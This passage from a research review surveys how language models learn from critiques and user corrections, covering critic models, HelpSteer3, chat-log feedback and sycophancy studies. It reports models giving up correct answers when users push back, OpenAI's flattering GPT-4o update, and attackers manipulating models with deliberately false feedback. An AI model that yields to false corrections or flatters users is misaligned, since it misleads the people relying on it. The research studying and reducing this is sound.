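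The reviewer was GPT-5-nano, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with criticism from people. As a partial test, GPT-5-nano also imitated the vague comments of ordinary users, which lowered the average by 2.5 points compared with professional-style reviews. The method still relied on some scoring, because Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the initial training answers and scores to decide which critiques counted as praise. Requests for concise answers also caused a problem, because the answers became shorter each round.

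Training the model to write the critique helped Song and colleagues alongside reinforcement learning, but it worked badly as the main training target for Luo and colleagues. Their model's score on the mathematics tests fell to 9.1% when it learned only to write brief critiques. In the 2023 ILF study, a model trained to write both a critique and a revision won 26.1% of comparisons with human summaries, compared with 36.0% for ILF.

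### When the critique is wrong

A model trained to follow critiques may follow bad ones too. In ILF, if an annotator's critique wrongly dated *Frankenstein* to 1831, the selection step would favour a revision with that date, because it checks only whether the revision follows the critique. Fine-tuning would then teach the model the wrong year. In the programming version, tests would reject a program that stopped working because it followed a mistaken critique. Chen and colleagues also checked the critiques by hand.

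Keeping the critique in the input creates a different risk, because whoever controls that text can control the quality of the answers. When Luo and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, their model scored 68.5% with praise for accuracy and clarity in its input, but 17.1% with a complaint about incoherent and incomplete work. The original model had scored 63.8%. An ordinary instruction-following model scored 76% to 78% with either kind of comment. The trained model therefore gives answers of the quality that the feedback describes. Luo and colleagues did not test whether it would accept a false criticism of a correct draft.

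*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that training on full critiques can teach models to follow them indiscriminately. It also says that attackers can manipulate a model's behaviour with deliberately false feedback, and recommends that systems track where feedback comes from and how far to trust it.

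## Can models learn to criticise and edit answers from human examples?

ILF uses each human critique once, to improve a single training example. A model that learned to write such critiques could criticise any new draft, and a model that learned from human revisions could use the critique to revise it. OpenAI researchers tried both early on in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Their models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a draft placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision named the game, Minecraft.

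Paid labellers wrote over 6,000 questions with summaries, then wrote critiques and revisions of the models' summaries. They also marked whether each summary had a flaw and whether each critique was helpful. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all these tasks together.

### Help for evaluators and for revisions

Labellers then looked for faults in new summaries, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. They found about 50% more faults with the critiques, though many of the extra faults were minor. They found at least one fault in 78% of the summaries written by the model when they had critiques, compared with 54% when they worked alone.

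To check whether labellers were just accepting false criticisms, Saunders and colleagues also used summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote these summaries judged similar shares of the labellers' critiques valid, 71% with the model's help and 73% without it. Labellers rated the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of a prompted model similar to InstructGPT, but less often than human critiques.

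The benefit for revisions was less clear. Large models usually improved their summaries, but they could do this without a critique. Critiques gave an advantage only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. The smallest models barely improved their summaries with either method.

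### Spotting a fault and stating it

A model may be able to tell that a summary is poor without being able to explain why. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways:

- **By rating.** The model estimates the probability that each summary has a flaw, and the one with the lower estimate wins.
- **By critique.** The model criticises each summary, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the summary with the less serious one wins.

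Choosing summaries by rating gave better results than choosing them by critique, so the ratings contained information that the critiques left out. The gap was about the same for small and large models. Ratings also did better in logic puzzles, but critiques did better in addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that large models may detect faults that they don't state. They also suggest another reason why a model might predict a flaw but not describe it. The model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries often contain errors, without having found a specific flaw to criticise.

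### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF, and the model learned mainly from human rankings of critiques. Contractors put subtle bugs into the code, described them, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Knowing where the bug was helped them tell which critiques had found it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

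On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but its critiques contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false claims. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

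Training worked clearly better than prompting on the inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a prompted model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its original training to miss as few. The advantage was smaller on natural errors, where CriticGPT made fewer false claims than prompted ChatGPT but needed an extra search over possible critiques to be more thorough. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether CriticGPT's critiques led to better revisions.

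### How HelpSteer3 collected feedback and edits

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia built a complete system for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, with separate models for feedback and editing. The requests came from real ChatGPT conversations and covered general questions, science, programming and languages other than English. For each request, the researchers generated answers with two models chosen from a wide range of open models.

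Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer. The feedback was 2 to 10 sentences long and began with a rating on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could look up facts online but could not use language models. Science and programming tasks went to people with relevant degrees or work experience. Over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries took part. Other annotators then edited the answers according to the feedback and summarised their changes.

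Wang and colleagues removed much of this material before training:

| What they left out | Why |
|---|---|
| Feedback from anyone outside the three annotators whose verdicts agreed best | Outlying verdicts tended to be mistaken |
| Answers on which even these three disagreed widely | Someone had probably missed or misunderstood something important |
| Answers that most annotators found perfect, from editing | They left nothing to improve |
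| Answers that most annotators found not helpful, from editing | They needed a complete rewrite |
| Feedback that called the answer perfect, from the editing examples | It suggested no change |
| Feedback that the editor had not acted on, from the editing examples | The edit model should learn to use all the feedback it receives |

The last step required some guesswork because nobody had recorded which comments each editor used. Llama 3.3 70B inferred which points the editor had addressed by comparing the feedback with the editor's summary of changes. After filtering, 81,642 answers with feedback and 14,461 with edits remained. The edit model's training data included few drafts that were wrong throughout, so the model may handle such drafts poorly.

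### Training the two models

Both models started as Llama 3.3 70B. The feedback model learned to write an annotator's feedback from the request and the answer. The edit model learned to write the human edit from the request, the answer and the feedback. The training examples included the feedback comments in every possible order, so that the edit model would not depend on their order.

Trained only to imitate human edits, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback clearly called for improvements. Wang and colleagues think this happened because human editors keep most of the original wording. Training scores the model token by token, so a model that copies the draft gets most of the tokens right.

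To stop the edit model from returning answers unchanged, the researchers built a third dataset from 3,274 answers. It paired good edits with two kinds of bad ones: exact copies of the draft and human edits that ignored the feedback. Annotators had often ignored the feedback early in the project, before the researchers had the work redone. After reinforcement learning with a reward model based on these pairs, the edit model no longer returned unchanged answers.

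When the system is in use, the feedback model writes ten comments on a draft. A program drops any that call the draft perfect and picks up to three of the rest at random. The edit model then writes one revision.

### Results on Arena Hard

The main test was Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, many about programming and mathematics. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval works similarly but uses easier requests and adjusts its scores for answer length.

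| Model that wrote the drafts | Arena Hard, drafts | Arena Hard, revisions | AlpacaEval, drafts | AlpacaEval, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

The weaker model's gain of 12.4 points is far larger than chance would explain. The feedback and edit models started as copies of that model, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger language model. But the weaker model's revised answers still scored about ten points below Nemotron's unrevised drafts.

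Wang and colleagues raised Nemotron's score further by generating more text. They produced eight drafts, selected 16 useful comments on each, edited all eight, and had a reward model choose the best result, which ​brought the score to 91.0. After their initial experiments, they replaced the reward model with a newer one, and the score rose to 92.7. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 92.3, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the 92.7 score (91.5 to 93.6).

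Sampling can raise scores without any revision. Nemotron scored 88.5 when the original reward model chose the best of 16 unedited drafts. With the same reward model, feedback and editing raised the score by 2.5 points to 91.0. Changing the reward model added the other 1.7 points.

The two procedures probably didn't generate the same amount of text either. Wang and colleagues estimate that both generate about 16 times as much as a single answer, but eight drafts and eight edits would account for all of that without any feedback. The feedback model wrote 64 comments per draft to get 16 useful ones. If all 64 were as long as the human comments, about 438 characters each, they came to 28,000 characters per draft, or nearly 13 answers of average length. For eight drafts, the feedback alone would be about as long as 100 answers.

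A model can also learn from the system's final answers and then respond without the revision step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 88.8 after fine-tuning on about 22,000 of these answers, compared with 74.8 when the system revised Llama's own drafts once. The final answers were revised from Nemotron drafts, so part of this gain came from imitating a stronger model.

### Does the feedback matter?

An edit model could improve answers just by learning what good edits look like, without using the feedback. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an edit model on the same examples with the feedback removed. They also replaced one or both of the trained models with Nemotron, prompted to do the same job. All the drafts in the table came from Nemotron.

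| Set-up | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 |
| Trained feedback, edit model with reinforcement learning | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 |
| Trained feedback, edit model with imitation only | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 |
| No feedback, edit model with imitation only | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 |
| Trained feedback, prompted editing | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 |
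| Prompted feedback, prompted editing | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 |

The cleanest test of feedback compares the two edit models trained only by imitation. The model with feedback scored 86.4, and the one without it scored 84.5, slightly below the drafts. The difference could be real even though the intervals overlap. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about √(1.5² + 1.4²), or 2.1 points, slightly more than the observed 1.9. By the same calculation, the full system's two-point gain over the drafts is also just within the margin of error. Both scores come from the same requests, so comparing them request by request might give a clearer answer.

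The order was reversed on AlpacaEval, where the edit model scored 67.4 without feedback, the highest score in the table, and 64.4 with it. On MT Bench, a test of medium difficulty, feedback made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps only with harder requests, which need more specific corrections. That is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark at each level of difficulty.

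The evidence for training the models instead of prompting them is better. The trained pair scored 2.4 points higher on Arena Hard than the prompted pair, with a margin of error of about 1.9. Nemotron's own feedback was four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail. The resulting answers averaged 3,587 characters, compared with 2,614 for the trained pair, so length alone can't explain the trained pair's higher score.

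The larger gain for Llama-3.3-70B, 12.4 points, may come partly from what the edit model learned about good answers in general. Wang and colleagues didn't test an edit model on Llama's drafts without feedback, so their results don't show how much of this gain came from the feedback.

People also compared revised answers with Nemotron's ordinary ones on 50 general requests, of which 44 gave usable results. They preferred the revised answer in 16 cases and the ordinary one in 7, and rated the two about the same in 21. Most preferences were slight. If the revised and ordinary answers were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 23 preferences would occur about 9% of the time. The revised answers also came from the version with heavy sampling, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the feedback itself made the difference.

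### Imitating critiques or earning rewards for them

More recent work has used human critiques mainly to reward a critic, as CriticGPT's training used human rankings. In the experiments below, a critic reads two answers, critiques both and chooses which is better. Training usually rewards only the choice. With two options, the critic will often choose correctly by luck, and the reward then reinforces its critique even if the critique is poor.

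In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training such critics. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques from a HelpSteer3 dataset, and 48,000 comparisons that recorded only which answer people preferred. The table shows average scores on seven tests of choosing the better answer.

| Training | Examples | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
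| Imitating the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the right choice and for agreeing with the human critique | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Training the smaller model to imitate 12,000 examples made it slightly worse than prompting alone. Training with rewards on the same examples worked better. The method in that row, from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), checks a model's critique against a list of points drawn from human assessments.

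EnGRICH extends this idea to examples without a human critique. First, a large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a short list of points that a good critique should make. A second model learns to write such lists for new pairs of answers. A third labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is:

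q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. If the critic chooses the right answer, its reward is 1 + λq, where q is the critique's score and λ sets the weight of that score. The reward is zero if the critic chooses the wrong answer, however good its critique is.

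Li and colleagues also gave the critiques to two other models, which used them to revise answers to mathematics, programming and open-ended problems. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of the other trained critics. Some of the benefit may come from Qwen3.7-Max, which interpreted the human critiques for the critics and is much larger than either of them.

A critic can also learn from the revisions its critiques lead to. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic both for judging mathematical solutions correctly and for critiques that lead to better revisions. It reports that fine-tuning on examples alone did not produce thorough critiques. For news summaries, which have no single correct answer, *Critique-RL* (2025) takes the reward from a model that scores quality, so this step needs no human critiques.

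### Trained critics and prompted models

Training on human critiques can bring a fairly small critic close to the accuracy of a much stronger prompted model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained critics with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Like EnGRICH, their method rewards a correct choice and adds a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human one. The next table shows average accuracy over seven tests at choosing the answer people preferred.

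| Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 74.6% |
| o3, prompted | 73.4% |
| 32-billion-parameter critic, trained with human critiques | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 66.7% |

The trained critic scored 83.2% on test examples from HelpSteer3, the source of its human critiques. This was level with o3 and slightly above GPT-5. The prompted models in this comparison all date from 2025, and a current leading model would probably do better than the trained critic.

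The bonus for matching human critiques helped the smaller critic less than the paper reports. The paper gives average scores of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven individual scores with the bonus average 63.4%, which makes the gain 1.8 points.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful a critique is for revision. Wang and colleagues found that even when models chose correctly, their critiques missed the main points of the human critique in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human critique was the only standard, so some of those critiques may have made other valid points.

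They therefore tested revision directly. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts, the smaller trained critic critiqued them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made only the changes specified in the critiques. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, the drafts solved 77.1% of the exercises. Revisions solved 82.3% with a critic rewarded only for its choices and 87.2% with the critic trained on human critiques, a difference of eight exercises out of 164. On MATH-500, the difference between the critics was 1.4 points.

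Wang and colleagues did not use a prompted leading model as the critic in this revision test, and Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH's critiques only with those of other small critics. Both studies used general-purpose models as editors, so neither repeated HelpSteer3's experiment of training an editor on human edits.

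## How much do users' corrections help, and what happens when the user is wrong?

Nvidia recruited thousands of annotators to write the critiques in HelpSteer3. Users also comment on drafts, and chat logs collect their comments at no extra cost. These comments are harder to use than annotators' critiques because they are short, often mix criticism with new requests, and are sometimes wrong.

### Finding feedback in chat logs

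Researchers usually have a language model read each conversation and label every user message after the first. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took five types of feedback from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. In the *Frankenstein* conversation, they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I meant the first edition." |
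| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, it was 1818. 1831 is the revised edition." |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks." |

Any other message, such as a question on a new topic, counts as no feedback.

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, some from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare chatbots. More than half of the user messages late in a conversation contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none.

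Larger counts rely on this kind of automatic labelling, so they are approximate. Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried an earlier request again and included some feedback. Only 1% were praise.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues read some of the praised answers and found cases where users had praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A model trained to repeat praised answers would learn from these too.

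Some comments also apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and other users may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model remove such comments. The model judged 48% of the feedback relevant to anyone asking the same question and kept it. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

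### Is it better to revise or start again?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a strong model improve an answer. They collected requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback, and GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the old draft and the user's comment. A reward model then scored both.

On the LMSYS conversations, the revision beat the fresh answer 48% of the time when the reward model was given the user's comment, and 19% when it wasn't. The 19% is hard to interpret because a reward model given only the first request has no basis for rewarding a change the user asked for later, such as a label on a plot's y-axis.

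The 48% figure counts more against the idea that feedback helps, but the comparison changed two things at once, because the revising model received both a comment and a draft from an older, weaker model. The revision may have picked up faults from the draft, which would hide some of the comment's benefit.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on sets of 20,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

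| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, revisions | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on revisions worked better than training on fresh answers in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, but worse in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may then follow the instructions less closely.

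### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' feedback does help and that automatic judges fail to notice. To know for certain what was wrong with each draft, they planted the errors themselves. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard requests, mostly programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer:

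- One reversed a cause and its effect.
- One left out a crucial detail. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete every account.
- One replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one.
- One inverted a piece of logic, such as "true" for "false".

Gemini also wrote a brief comment, like one a user might type, on how to fix the error. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty draft with and without the comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the comment with the fix, judged whether each revision had fixed the error. The second part of the study repeated the comparison with 1,000 comments from real conversations.

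| Share of problems solved | Gemini 3 Flash, no feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, feedback | Qwen3-8B, no feedback | Qwen3-8B, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the running text of the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9%, a slightly larger gain.)

Vaguer comments helped less. Comments that identified the problem but didn't give the solution added about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. Comments that said only "wrong" added about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

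These results contradict those of Liu and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because the baselines differ. Both revisions here started from the same draft, so the experiment shows that feedback beats unaided revision. It didn't compare revision with feedback to a fresh answer by a strong model, which might have avoided the planted error.

The figures for real conversations are also less reliable. To check the grader, people labelled some of the same revisions, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

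κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree. The chance agreement pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own totals of "solved" and "not solved" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if both graders mark 80% of revisions as solved, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Actual agreement of 76% then gives a kappa of (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

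Kappa was a strong 0.81 for the planted errors but 0.24 for the real conversations, based on 63 revisions. Random grading errors would blur the difference between revisions with and without feedback, not create one. But this grader checked whether the revision did what the comment asked, which favours revisions written to follow the comment. If the user was mistaken, a revision that adopted the mistake would count as a success.

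### Why did the judge prefer the other revision?

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each draft directly, this time without seeing the user's comment. In the real conversations, it preferred the revision Gemini 3 Flash wrote without feedback 55% of the time and the one written with feedback 33% of the time. This could be reasonable where both revisions solved the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at just the cases where, according to the grader, only the revision with feedback had solved it.

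| Drafts and reviser | Cases | Judge chose the revision that solved the problem | Judge chose the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Their explanation is that a model that can't find an error when revising can't find it when judging either. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions and chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. The judge also seems to have favored changes to tone and layout, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. Revisions made with feedback changed more of the content.

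The planted errors are better evidence for this explanation, since in those cases one answer really was faulty. The 34% for real conversations probably exaggerates the bias, because the judge wasn't shown the user's complaint and the ratings used to select these cases agreed only weakly with people's.

The title's claim that language models "can not detect" the signal is also too strong. The judge chose the original o3 answers over the faulty copies at least 96.6% of the time, so it could usually detect a planted error when nothing else differed, though the 205 cases in the table were harder than average.

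If the diagnosis is right, the negative results of Liu and colleagues are weaker evidence, because all their scores came from a reward model or from GPT-4. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so nobody yet knows how much of the 20-point loss on WildBench would disappear with a fairer judge.

### Training on users' conversations

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of a draft and a revision based on the user's comment. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers the model had rewritten from scratch.

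| Training | Simulated user's verdict | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Revised with the user's comment | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

For the first column, OpenAI's o3 stood in for the user and compared each answer with ChatGPT's original one. The users' comments added 5.7 points to that score but hardly anything to the scores on the two standard tests. One possible reason is that some comments didn't fit the new drafts. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, which Jin and colleagues replaced with Llama's.

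Filtering out poor revisions mattered far more. Without a reward model to do this, the gains over the untrained model shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the simulated users' verdicts and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard tests. If the reward model had the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, it would also have discarded some good corrections.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO, the self-distillation method, using the user's next message as feedback, without having the model write a revision. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet and complains when the model replies "YES, water is wet". Training then makes the extra words less likely. Messages unrelated to the draft barely change the probabilities of its words, so the model learns little from them.

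Training on 14,000 conversations raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and programming requests. The researchers had selected conversations rich in feedback. With a random sample, Qwen3-8B gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

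*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more selective approach, splitting each comment into parts before training. For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy with a kitchen and request an unrelated poem in one message. The correction changes the model's default behaviour, the analogy request trains a separate component that decides when such extras are appropriate, and the poem request isn't used for training.

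Sorting feedback doesn't help if the user doesn't know that the answer is wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the users. In one set of tests, the user saw the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to update. There, 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the user had thanked it.

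On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal.

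### When the user is wrong

Suppose the model correctly dates *Frankenstein* to 1818 and the user replies, "No, it was 1831." If the model apologises and changes its answer, it is being sycophantic, which means going along with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they found that five leading assistants were sycophantic and that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

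Sycophancy doesn't appear to come mainly from training on human preferences, although many researchers concluded that such training causes it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already gave up 51% to 61% of their correct answers when a user argued against them. Preference training lowered this figure for two models and raised it by 3 points for the third. Human ratings can still make sycophancy worse, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o.

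### How often do models give in?

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on what the user says. Laban and colleagues found in an early experiment that models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), newer models changed only 4% to 11% of their answers after the same question, but 15% to 34% when the user made a false claim. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), every model tested gave in more often when the user's challenge named a particular wrong answer.

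Most of these figures measure only the harm from a user's doubt, but doubt can also prompt a model to find a real mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer.

| Model, questions and length limit | Drafts correct | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts harmed | Change in accuracy |
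|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, 96 tokens | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science, 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 points |

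When the Qwen models had room to reason, they repaired far more wrong answers and harmed about as many correct ones or slightly more. OLMo-2's loss is within the margin of error but fits the break-even rule. At OLMo-2's repair and harm rates, a challenge helps only if fewer than 74% of the drafts are correct.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found no such benefit on short factual questions, where challenges without any content made correct answers wrong and didn't fix wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference, since further reasoning can rule out a multiple-choice option but can't supply a missing fact.

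Users who state an answer are much more persuasive. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user argue with a model for three turns. The user argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer otherwise. The arguments included invented evidence, appeals to experts and repetition.

The last column of the next table applies the break-even rule to these results. If a model accepts a share r of true corrections and a share h of false ones, corrections raise its accuracy only when more than h/(r + h) of them are true.

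| Model | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Share that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 43% |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.0% | 67.8% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 49% |

Llama accepted almost every correction, so its final answers were about as good as the user's. GPT-4o was somewhat better at distinguishing right corrections from wrong ones, but it still gave up half of its correct answers. In ordinary use, people may object mostly when an answer is wrong, in which case corrections would help even these models.

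*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2026. Each question included a claim, either true or false, that contradicted the model's own answer. When the claim came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time. When it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook, the rates were 98% for Sonnet and 27% for Opus. Opus was misled less often partly because it rarely adopted any claim that contradicted its answer, even when the source was described as reliable.

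Shapira and colleagues found that models followed false claims about as often when told that the user would never see the answer. They conclude that pleasing the user isn't the main cause of sycophancy. On this view, sycophancy comes from the same process that lets a model learn from a good correction, and the model goes wrong by giving an unsupported claim too much weight.

### Teaching models which corrections to accept

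If sycophancy and useful revision share a mechanism, suppressing sycophancy should also reduce useful revision, and several experiments found that it does. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models also accepted fewer claims from reliable sources. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it no longer abandoned any correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in that test, so the trade-off may be smaller when it can reason first.

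Tan and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours through training. Their method, Holistic DPO, uses three kinds of paired examples:

- In the first, the better answer is the correct one, before any argument begins.
- In the second, the user argues for something false, and the better reply refutes the claim and keeps the correct answer.
- In the third, the user argues for something true, and the better reply agrees and changes the answer.

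A model trained only on the first two kinds could do well by never changing its answer, which the third kind penalises. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B became harder to mislead and more likely to accept true corrections. On questions about safe behaviour, its accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4.2% to 76.5%.

The test questions were new to the model, but they came from the same collections as the training questions, and the arguments used the same techniques, so the gain may be smaller with real users. The training examples also rely on stored answers to determine when the model should give way. In a conversation, the model has to do without them, and if it hasn't learned when *Frankenstein* came out, it will have trouble distinguishing a correct date from a wrong one given by a confident user.

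## How is an answer checked and rewritten against retrieved documents?

When a user disputes a date in a model's answer, a search can often settle the question. In standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model searches before it answers, so it can base the search only on the question. A system that writes a draft first can also search for the claims in the draft.

### Searching with a draft

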